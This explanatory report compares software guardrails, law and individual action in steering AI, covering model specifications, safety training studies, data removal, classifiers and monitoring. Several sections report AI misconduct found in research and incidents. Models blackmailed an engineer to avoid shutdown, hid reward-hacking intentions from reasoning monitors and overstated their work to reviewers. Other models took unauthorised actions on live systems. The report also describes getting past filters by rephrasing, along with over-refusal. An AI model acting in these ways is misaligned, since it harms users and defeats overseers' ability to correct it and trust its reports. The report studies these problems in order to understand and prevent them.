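# Software guardrails, legal regulation and individual action in steering AI toward good outcomes

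## What guardrails, regulation and individual action are, and where each acts

People can steer artificial intelligence (AI) toward good outcomes in roughly three ways, which often overlap. They can build technical limits into the software, pass laws that bind the companies behind it, or act on their own initiative, as employees, researchers, users or parents, when neither law nor software compels them.

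A guardrail is a technical measure that limits or shapes what an AI system does. Engineers can train a chatbot to decline requests for weapon designs, for example, or use a separate program to screen users' messages before they reach the chatbot. Regulation means binding legal rules and their enforcement, including liability in court, where a judge or jury can make a company pay for harm. A company's public promise that no court or agency can enforce is a voluntary pledge, not regulation. Individual action is what a person or small team does by choice, beyond what law or software compels. Examples include an engineer refusing to approve a launch and an outsider publishing a flaw that a company would rather keep quiet. This report uses "lever" to mean any of the three.

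Politicians often say "guardrails" when they mean laws. US President Donald Trump told the television programme *60 Minutes* in November 2026 that "I don't mind guardrails", but added that he did not want regulations to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Two months earlier, Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) used the word for government oversight. The clearest example is the Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which proposed "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the ten guardrails focused on testing, transparency and accountability, and the government suggested three ways of writing them into law. In December 2025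 it dropped the proposal and chose to rely on existing law, as IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reported. That decision did not change any software, including the filters on chatbots.

### How a model gets made, and where a lever can reach it

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple calculating units. The strengths of the connections between them, called weights, determine what the model produces. The model acquires these weights in training; nobody writes them by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped prepare, divides the work into six stages.

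The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, first collects data, much of it from the internet. Staff clean the data by removing duplicates and some harmful material, and they can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights when it gets things wrong. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. They test the result and repeat the process until they are satisfied with how the model performs.

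At that point there is a model but not yet a product. GPT-5 was a model, for instance, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combined several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Filters are added at this fourth stage, system integration, because a filter is a separate component that checks the model's inputs or outputs. The next stage is release. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, may be the developer itself or a customer, such as a shop that builds its customer-service bot on another company's model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. After release, developers collect feedback and make corrections, mostly by training the model a little further or changing the software around it, which avoids the cost of repeating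 pre-training.

Each lever has some opening at every stage:

| Stage | Guardrails | Regulation | Individual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Removal of dangerous or private material | Copyright and privacy law | Objections from staff or from people whose work is in the data |
| Pre-training | Security around the weights | Rules on access to chips and data | Researchers' choice of which projects to join |
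| Post-training and testing | Training the model to decline or to take care | Duties to test and to disclose results | An engineer's refusal to sign off |
| System integration | Filters, limits on the tools a model can use | Safety duties for products | A designer's case for a safer default |
| Release | Access only through the developer's servers | Conditions on sale, age limits | An executive's decision to delay, an insider's warning |
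| Use and correction | Monitoring, retraining, withdrawal | Incident reports, fines, court orders | Complaints, published flaws, lawsuits |

These openings are far from equal, because very few people outside the company know what it is doing before release. Bengio and colleagues report that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. An employee can object to a bad test result in the week it comes in, but a legislator can do so only if a law already forces the company to disclose it.

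After release, how well guardrails and regulation work depends largely on where the model's weights are. If they are on the developer's servers, the developer can add a filter the day after it notices a problem. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and people who download one can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a hosted model and run it unmonitored. A legal order to the developer also comes too late for copies already in circulation.

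Testing before release does not reliably reduce the need for later correction. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how a model performs in tests and what it does in real use, and note that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Developers therefore have good reason to spread guardrails over training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one safeguard may catch what another misses. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy by its usual name, defence-in-depth.

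### Speed limits and speed bumps

The most influential account of how such different things can all steer behaviour is *The Law of the Horse*, by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999). It replied to the American judge Frank Easterbrook, who had told a conference of internet lawyers in the 1990s that there was no more a law of cyberspace than a "law of the horse". Lessig argued that law is only one of four kinds of constraint that regulate what people do. Law threatens punishment, norms work through a community's disapproval, and the market works through price. The fourth constraint is architecture, which offline is the physical world as people find it or have built it, and online is code.

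Speed limits and speed bumps illustrate the contrast. Both are meant to slow drivers, but the limit does so by law and the bump by changing the road, as Lessig (2006) observes in *Code 2.0*. Calo (2014), in *Code, Nudge, or Notice?*, calls the speed bump the classic illustration of regulation by architecture. A driver can ignore the limit and is fined only if an officer stops the car and the ticket stands. The bump works immediately and without an officer, even on drivers who never saw a sign. It keeps working until someone removes it, but it slows ambulances as well as other traffic.

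In Lessig's example, a burglar who breaks into a house may face legal punishment for trespass and the neighbours' contempt, but only afterwards, and only if other people decide to impose these penalties. A lock on the door acts during the attempt, and it stops even a thief who doesn't know it is a lock.

In these terms, guardrails are architecture and regulation is law. Individual action works largely through norms: an engineer who objects in a meeting usually cannot punish anyone, but can make a careless launch embarrassing. A person may also act through architecture by writing a filter, or through law by going to court. The market affects all three, but it is not a lever here because nobody in particular controls it. A company with a strict filter may lose customers, an employee who resigns gives up a salary, and a president hesitates to regulate because of competition with China. Bengio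 and colleagues note that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. *Demystifying Lessig* (Mayer-Schonberger, 2008) criticised the role of market choices in Lessig's theory, but even a sceptic of the theory would find it hard to leave the market out of an account of AI.

Calling guardrails architecture can make them sound sturdier than they are. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, stress that law guides people who could still disobey, whereas some code removes the option. One of their examples is a golf cart with satellite positioning that cannot leave its path. Most AI guardrails do not remove the option. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on them have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. As Lessig put it, "Locks can be picked, but that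 does not mean locks are useless," and a guardrail that only makes misuse harder is still worth having.

Lessig described four constraints on a single person, but with AI they mostly act on different parties. The guardrail acts on the model and its user, the law binds the company, and norms influence the people who work there. A law therefore usually changes what a chatbot does by getting someone to change the guardrails. Lessig called this indirect regulation and used smoking as his example. A government can ban cigarettes outright, but it can also tax them, which works through the market, pay for advertisements that turn opinion against smokers, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine, which changes the architecture of the cigarette. He wrote that the question for a regulator is always "Which mix is optimal?"

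How well indirect regulation works depends on who writes the code. Lessig's evidence was the American controls on encryption, the technique of scrambling messages. The controls did not stop enthusiasts from getting encryption software elsewhere, but they did discourage companies such as Netscape and IBM from building it into products, because the government could credibly threaten a business. By the same reasoning, the law can probably do much to control a company that runs a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) on its own servers, but much less to control someone who alters downloaded weights at home.

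Lessig said less about norms, and this matters for judging what individuals can do. In *Revisiting Code-as-Law* (2024), Heller argued that Lessig had glossed over norms in favour of code and law, although norms had been central to how the internet came to be governed. Heller also rejected the idea that the four constraints simply add up, since each shapes the others. Heller argued that when the other constraints fail, people turn back to law and demand it.

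### What counts as a good outcome

In the plainest sense, a good outcome is one that avoids harm. It must also bring benefits, such as an earlier diagnosis or a pupil finally understanding fractions, because an AI system that did nothing would avoid nearly all harm. The third sense is that people have a fair say, meaning they can influence or contest decisions that affect them. This is the easiest to forget because a company can prevent harm and deliver benefits without asking anyone. Software can enforce a rule more completely and cheaply than courts can, as *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) points out, and when commercial interests choose the architecture, they create what Lessig called "a kind of privatized law".

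A lever can serve one of these and fail another. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot at one in the morning that she can't see the point of going on. The developer has installed a classifier, a program that sorts messages into allowed and disallowed. At any sign of self-harm, the system shows a crisis line number and ends the conversation. This stops the chatbot from encouraging her to harm herself, the worst thing it could have done, but also from keeping her talking until she agreed to wake her mother, which might have been the best. The same classifier may mistakenly block a pupil writing an essay on *Hamlet*. And nobody asked teenagers or their parents whether they wanted it to work this way.

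A law that kept minors off chatbots would do no better on the second count, and would succeed on the first only if providers could tell who is a minor. Lessig pointed out in 1999 that a child can hardly hide being a child in a shop, but can do so online. She can give a false age unless every adult has to prove theirs. A designer inside the company might instead persuade colleagues to keep the conversation open and steer it towards human help. This could serve her better than the filter or the ban, though long conversations carry their own risk. Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of people who use AI companion apps show signs of growing loneliness and withdrawal. If she is harmed, her parents can sue, which gives them some say, but only afterwards.

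Guardrails, regulation and individual action depend on one another. A filter needs somebody willing to build it, and perhaps a rule that stops a rival from gaining by leaving it out. A rule needs a technical measure to require, and people who will speak up when a company breaks it. Judging which lever matters most means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If a company had its filter before any statute required one, little of the credit for the filter belongs to the statute, though the statute may have helped keep the filter in place once money got tight. The shares of credit also won't add up to one, because an outcome can depend fully on each of several actions. If a speed bump exists because a resident complained, a council voted and an engineer drew the plans, the cars would still be speeding had any one of them not acted.

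## Behaviour trained into the model

The guardrail closest to the model is the behaviour its developer trains into it. A model trained to decline requests for bomb-making instructions will usually decline them even without a filter, whichever product it is used in. Most of this behaviour comes from post-training, which cannot start until someone decides which outputs to reward.

### Writing down how the model should behave

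OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. Staff at each company write the text, and Anthropic also credits outsiders and several Claude models with contributions.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Model Spec gives every policy and instruction a level of authority, and that the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. A hard safety boundary overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, but a request to be roasted conflicts only with a weaker policy against abuse, so the model should generally go along with it. OpenAI sets few unbreakable rules and many adjustable defaults, to leave users and business customers as much freedom as safety allows.

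In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. The company wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions run out. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists the values as staying faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, strengthening people's ability to act for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style instructions and added a section on human oversight, under which a model should stay correctable and not evade monitoring or shutdown.

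Anthropic relies more on explanation. Its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document that sets out the company's intentions and the reasons for them. According to the introduction to *Claude's Constitution*, the document is written primarily for Claude, and all other training and guidance should be consistent with it. It covers only the mainline models on general release, and Anthropic also builds models for specialised uses that don't fully fit it.

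Both companies admit that their models fall short of these texts. OpenAI concedes that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick notes. The documents are useful to outsiders mainly because they help them tell whether a model's behaviour is a mistake or a policy. If a chatbot flatters a user into a bad investment and its developer has published a commitment to honesty, the developer can't easily claim that it meant the model to do that.

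### From the document to the weights

The developer next turns the text into training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic produced one set. Anthropic divided the constitution into short sections and had Claude invent situations in which a user needs advice on a hard problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude reviewed and improved each situation, then wrote a reply, having been instructed to follow the constitution. Finally, it reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to follow that section more closely. Training a model to reproduce such replies is called supervised fine-tuning.

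Examples can't cover everything, so developers also use ratings. People, or another AI model working from the written specification, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a separate program, the preference model, to predict those picks. In the standard formula, if it gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. In the next step, called reinforcement learning, developers run the main model on many prompts, score its answers, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

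The model therefore learns whatever behaviour scored well, which may differ from what the document's writers meant. Kutasov and colleagues encountered this problem when they used Anthropic's preference model to pick good examples of an AI resisting temptation. Its picks worked worse than those of a language model that only checked whether the AI had resisted. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor grasp of proper behaviour in such situations.

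The last step is testing, some of which uses real conversations. In July 2026 Anthropic analysed 300,000 of them for *Claude’s values across models and languages*, placing Claude's answers on scales such as emotional warmth against rigour. Anthropic hopes to trace differences between models back to particular training decisions. Ordinary conversations give a model few chances to do something terrible, so developers also build artificial temptations, called honeypots, and count how often the model misbehaves.

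### Fixed rules or explained values

A specification can forbid an act, or explain what is at stake and leave the model to work out what follows. Anthropic mostly does the latter. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make it harder for a user to talk the model into something bad. But rules seldom foresee every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly can defeat their purpose, as with a rule that ends every conversation at the first sign of self-harm.

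Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard. The legal scholar Yuval Shany considers Claude's constitution mostly a set of standards, and the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports the view that this choice has consequences well beyond drafting style. One consequence is that the company that trained the model is the only body that regularly judges whether it applied a standard well, whereas courts give a legal standard its content by deciding cases in public over many years.

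Worked examples could partly fill the gap if they are hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so neither the model nor a reader learns what to do when considerations conflict. That seems a serious fault in a document that now relies more on judgement. If the examples are all easy, two people could agree on every one and still expect opposite behaviour in a difficult case.

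### Training a model to follow the law

Companies write the texts that set out how their models should behave, whatever form those texts take. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose drawing on law instead, because a democracy makes its laws through a public process that people can influence and contest. They distinguish this "legal alignment", which puts legal content into an AI system's design, from regulation, which binds the people and companies behind the system.

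Kolt and colleagues' most direct proposal is that a model should act as if the laws for humans applied to it, whether or not they do. A model writing advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims, and one building a website would respect copyright. California's and New York's laws on frontier models already take a loosely similar approach, since they list among the risks conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Kolt and colleagues also suggest borrowing the methods lawyers use to interpret unclear texts, such as reasoning from earlier cases, which might help a model apply a vague specification consistently. Their third suggestion is to use legal concepts as a blueprint for trust and cooperation, since the law has long dealt with agents who act on someone else's behalf.

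The first difficulty is deciding which law to use. A user in one country may be talking to a model on servers in a second, built by a company in a third, about a person in a fourth. Kolt and colleagues list all of these locations as possible grounds for choosing a jurisdiction and leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. Some legal concepts are also hard to apply to a language model. Many crimes depend on intent, and it is unclear what intent means for a model.

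Legal alignment also has a problem in countries with oppressive laws, where a model that obeyed every statute might help the police find dissidents. And plenty of harmful conduct is legal, including most bad advice. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" and say it is no substitute for regulation, which seems right. It gives a better answer to the question of who chose the rules, but training a model to follow them is as hard as before.

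### Which training carries over

No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet, so the value of trained behaviour as a guardrail depends on how far it generalises beyond the training examples. *Teaching Claude Why* is the most detailed public study of this generalisation at a frontier developer.

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas and found that some, including its own Claude 4 models, would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the blackmail test, the model handles a company's email and finds that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model, along with evidence that he is having an affair. Two other tests tempted the model to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime.

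Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety training had a gap because nearly all of it was chat, with no tools for the model to use. When given an email account and a goal, the model apparently treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. One piece of evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training belonged to the Claude character and the model could play other characters without it.

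The researchers then retrained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or the base models beneath them, in various ways. Both models had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have read about it. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptations like those in the test lowered its average misbehaviour on the three honeypots from 22% only to 15%. The researchers next produced replies to the same kind of case under an extra instruction to think about ethics and openness, and removed the instruction before training. The AI in these transcripts behaved the same way but explained itself better. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

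The dataset that Anthropic produced from sections of the constitution put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or dodging oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. This dataset matched the best result above with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though it contained no tools, no threats of shutdown and no AI facing temptation. The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution, misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

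| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, showing the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

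The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour. Training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on such cases, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

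Reasons may generalise better than examples because they leave less open to interpretation. A transcript in which an AI ignores the compromising email fits many lessons, including "leave that sort of email alone". An explanation of why blackmail is wrong rules out most of those lessons and also applies to cases that involve no email. Kutasov and colleagues favour an account along these lines but say they don't fully understand the mechanism, and the experiment doesn't isolate it. The enlarged set of test-like cases also contained reasoning, yet training on it produced worse audit results than training on the advice. Part of the benefit therefore probably came from training on something unlike the test, which leaves less room for learning the test itself.

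Another method was to continue pre-training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. In a separate experiment with a higher initial blackmail rate, this reduced the rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result from a similar idea. OpenAI trained a model on documents depicting either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The bad documents made behaviour worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. In realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of document made little difference. The documents and models differed from Anthropic's, which may fully explain the different results. But Kutasov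 and colleagues had checked whether the effect survived reinforcement learning by using tasks aimed at harmlessness, which were the most likely to help, so OpenAI's test was probably harsher.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements can both be true, because Kutasov and colleagues picked the best of many datasets by their scores on three honeypots. Their success shows that training can generalize broadly, but doesn't show that it usually does.

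Events in summer 2026 supported the less optimistic view. By May, Anthropic had applied its new methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. In July it reported three cases of Claude models getting into real computer systems, and in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test. The models were running without their cyber safeguards for the tests, and in the cases Anthropic reported, a contractor's misconfiguration had given them internet access. Even so, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Training on advice about Kyle's affair had evidently not done enough to correct these tendencies.

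### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also try to keep a model from acquiring a dangerous ability by removing the relevant material from its training data. Users can't extract knowledge the model never learned, however they word their prompts. This matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove other safeguards.

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material on hacking from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It did so because it planned to publish the weights of the model, which it presented as its most capable of its size, at a time of growing fear about AI-driven cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

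The removal made the model fail 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, but the model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor. Its score rose by 48 points in one generation, when it would have risen by 57.5 without the removal. On these figures, the removal reduced the gain by about a sixth. However, equal differences in test scores don't represent equal differences in danger, and the tasks the model could no longer do may have been the most dangerous ones.

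The likely reason is that hacking is mostly ordinary programming used for harm. A model that can find a bug to fix it has most of the skill needed to find one to exploit, and Moonshot was advertising this model's coding. Removal should work better for knowledge that is separate from everything else a model needs, such as the details of a particular pathogen, though Kimi's scores can't show whether it does. One test of one model is decent evidence that removal alone will not keep a strong open-weight coding model from being a capable hacker, but weak evidence about the method in general.

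Deletion also takes the knowledge away from everyone, including people who defend computer systems. Researchers publishing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* are studying how to keep sensitive knowledge in separate network modules instead, which a developer can switch on or off. The developer might then give a hospital's security team a version with a module switched on that is off for strangers.

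Anthropic also limited Claude Fable 5.2's progress during training in skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models, so the new model is about as good at them as the older Opus 5.5. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the company's announcement and describes the suspicion that followed, with users claiming that Claude was quietly sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Part of the distrust was left over from Fable 5, whose safeguards had weakened such work without notifying the user, until criticism made Anthropic back down. Anthropic announced the limit in Fable 5.2, but users still can't tell whether a poor answer comes from a deliberate limit or an ordinary mistake.

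### When training hides the fault

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. Penalising bad intentions in that reasoning can teach a model to leave them out while still misbehaving. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could sometimes pass by a shortcut, without solving the problem. They penalised it when its written reasoning showed that it meant to take one. With enough of this training, the model stopped mentioning its intentions but still took shortcuts at a significant rate, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

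A model can learn to hide a shortcut without intending to deceive, because reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more common. If training penalises mentioning a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the mention, and the second option keeps whatever reward the shortcut earns. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

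Training on cases like the test carries the same danger. Kutasov and colleagues warn that it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. In both cases, training changed what the developer relied on to find the fault. This is a good reason to keep some tests entirely out of training, even if the model then scores worse on them.

A model's written reasoning may become less useful to read even if nobody penalises it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to inspect the network's internal calculations directly.

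A model's reports on its own work can mislead in the same way. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes models whose write-ups convinced reviewers that the models had accomplished something when they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when an AI reviewer had been instructed to look for that kind of cheating. These are one user's observations rather than a measured rate, but they concern everyday work, which honeypots don't cover.

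### What refusals cost

A model that declined every request would never blackmail anyone and would get a perfect score on all three of Anthropic's honeypots, but it would also refuse every harmless request. Over-refusal, the habit of declining harmless requests, is a milder form of this fault. It arises because harmless and harmful requests often use the same words. For example, a programmer asks how to kill a process, a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is fatal, or a novelist asks for help writing a convincing poisoner. If raters penalise every dangerous answer but seldom penalise a needless refusal, the preference model will learn to favour refusal, and so will the main model.

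The usual remedy is to measure both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Testers write harmless requests that look dangerous, pair them with similar-looking dangerous ones, and count the mistakes on each side. If a developer reports only how many harmful requests its model declined, the public cannot tell how many harmless ones it also refused, and any model can improve the reported figure by refusing more. OpenAI's adjustable defaults and Anthropic's preference for judgement over rules are both partly attempts to keep refusals down.

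Over-refusal gets less attention than it deserves because the people it hurts rarely make the news. When a model refuses to tell a nurse a drug dose, the nurse looks it up elsewhere or guesses. Better training can reduce such failures but can't eliminate them, because a nurse and a poisoner may type the same words. The model's weights are also the same for both, so to answer one and refuse the other, a developer needs information from outside the model about who is asking.

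## Filters, monitoring and access limits around the model

A student revising for an exam and someone who wants to start an epidemic may both ask a chatbot how flu viruses adapt to new hosts. Developers add checks around the model to help tell such users apart. Some run before the user types anything, and others run days after the model answers.

### One request, from sign-up to ban

The user first needs an account. Many services ask only for an email address and a date of birth, which anyone can make up, but stricter ones require proof of identity. Techzine reported in June 2026 that Anthropic may store a scan of a government identity document, a photo or video of the user and "facial geometry", depending on the method. The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, expects such checks to deter some hackers and make it easier to link activity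 to one person, but also to drive some users away. An identity document establishes a user's name and age but doesn't show whether they intend to misuse the model.

A developer may also need a check it hasn't built. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

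When a developer decides who can use a model, a person's occupation is often more useful to know than their name. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. In an earlier scheme of this kind, Anthropic vetted users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, complied with company policies and kept its information secure. This vetting supplies some of the outside information that a model's weights can't contain. But a respectable laboratory can still employ a dangerous person or lose a password, and the student is unlikely to qualify for access.

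An input classifier checks the user's question before the model replies. It works only from the text of the conversation, so it can't verify the user's stated reason for asking. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and also high-risk work that security professionals do every day, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. They let through many lower-risk requests and should let through nearly all plainly harmless ones, such as debugging. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, but an input classifier usually has to rely on what the user says about both.

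A system can handle a flagged request without refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how, at Fable 5's launch, the system passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A student whose question about flu was flagged would have received a somewhat worse answer, and an attacker would have got no more help than Opus 4.8 could give.

If the question passes, the model may still decline because of its training. If it answers, an output classifier examines the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Because it checks the reply itself, the classifier can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, which the first check may miss. It can't determine what the user will do with the answer or what they have already learned from another company's model.

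Account-level review comes later, when software and staff look across many conversations for patterns, such as a series of questions that are harmless separately but together amount to a plan. It can't prevent the first answer, and it can easily miss someone who spreads the questions over several accounts. Companies also monitor the AI agents they run internally. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found several gaps in the system OpenAI was using for this in July.

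The company's last options are to ban the user or report them to the authorities. A banned user can open another account unless the company checks identities. Only a report can lead to action against the person outside the service, and that depends on an official taking it up. A mistaken report also does more damage to an innocent user than a mistake at any other step.

### Why most alarms are false

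As an invented example, suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would catch 950 dangerous conversations. It would also flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be real.

If a share *p* of conversations is dangerous, and the classifier flags a share *c* of the dangerous ones and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *c*. With 1,000 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 false alarms, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would catch 50 more dangerous conversations, while halving the false-alarm rate would spare about 50,000 harmless ones.

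The usual remedy is a second, more careful check on whatever the first one flagged. For example, this check might keep 95% of the true hits and only 1% of the false alarms.

| | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | about 100 million | |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 950 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
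| Still flagged after the second check | about 900 | about 1,000 | about 47% |

The second check clears about 99,000 harmless conversations that the first had flagged. If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, this would cut their work from about 8,400 hours to about 160. But the second check also dismisses nearly 50 dangerous conversations that the first had caught, which raises the number missed from 50 to just under 100.

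Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. If a weaker model answers instead, a developer could skip the second check and accept 100,000 slightly worse answers in 100 million conversations. If an alarm led straight to a police report, even the two-step version would be indefensible, because more than half of the reports would be about harmless conversations. It therefore makes sense to keep the consequences of a first alarm mild and reserve severe ones for cases that a person has read.

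The 1% in this example is also hard to achieve. The 100,000 false alarms are the harmless conversations that most resemble dangerous ones, such as those of virology students and crime novelists, so they are harder to clear than ordinary conversations. If the second check kept 10% of them, about 10,000 would remain and only one alarm in twelve would be real. To do much better than the first check, the second probably needs different information, such as the account's history.

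That history also helps reviewers catch people who keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who made 14 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier would also flag about 13 of those attempts, a pattern a reviewer could hardly overlook. Spreading the attempts over 14 new accounts would hide the pattern, which is a major reason to check identities despite the loss of privacy.

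### Layers that fail together

In the two-step check above, the system acts only if both checks agree. Developers also stack filters so that any one of them can block a request. This stops more attacks, but the filters' false alarms tend to add up.

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent. If the second filter misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, 6% of attacks will pass both. The second filter could still have a miss rate of 10% over all attacks, because it might catch nearly all of the ones the first filter also catches. A developer who tested the filters separately would get the same two scores in either case, and would have to test the whole system to learn how much the second filter adds.

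Different filters will probably miss some of the same attacks. Developers may build them from similar language models and train them on the same examples, so an unusual wording that gets past one has a good chance of getting past another. Attackers make this worse because they keep trying new wordings until one gets past every filter.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tested three filters on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attempts to get weapons information out of a model. Two were separate language models trained as classifiers, and the third was a linear probe, a simple formula that combines numbers the main model computes internally as it writes into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The probe's scores had less in common with the classifiers' scores than the two classifiers' scores had with each other. Combining the probe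 with one classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no extra computation to run. The researchers chose the weights in each combination on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the absolute results look slightly better than they should, but this applies to every pair.

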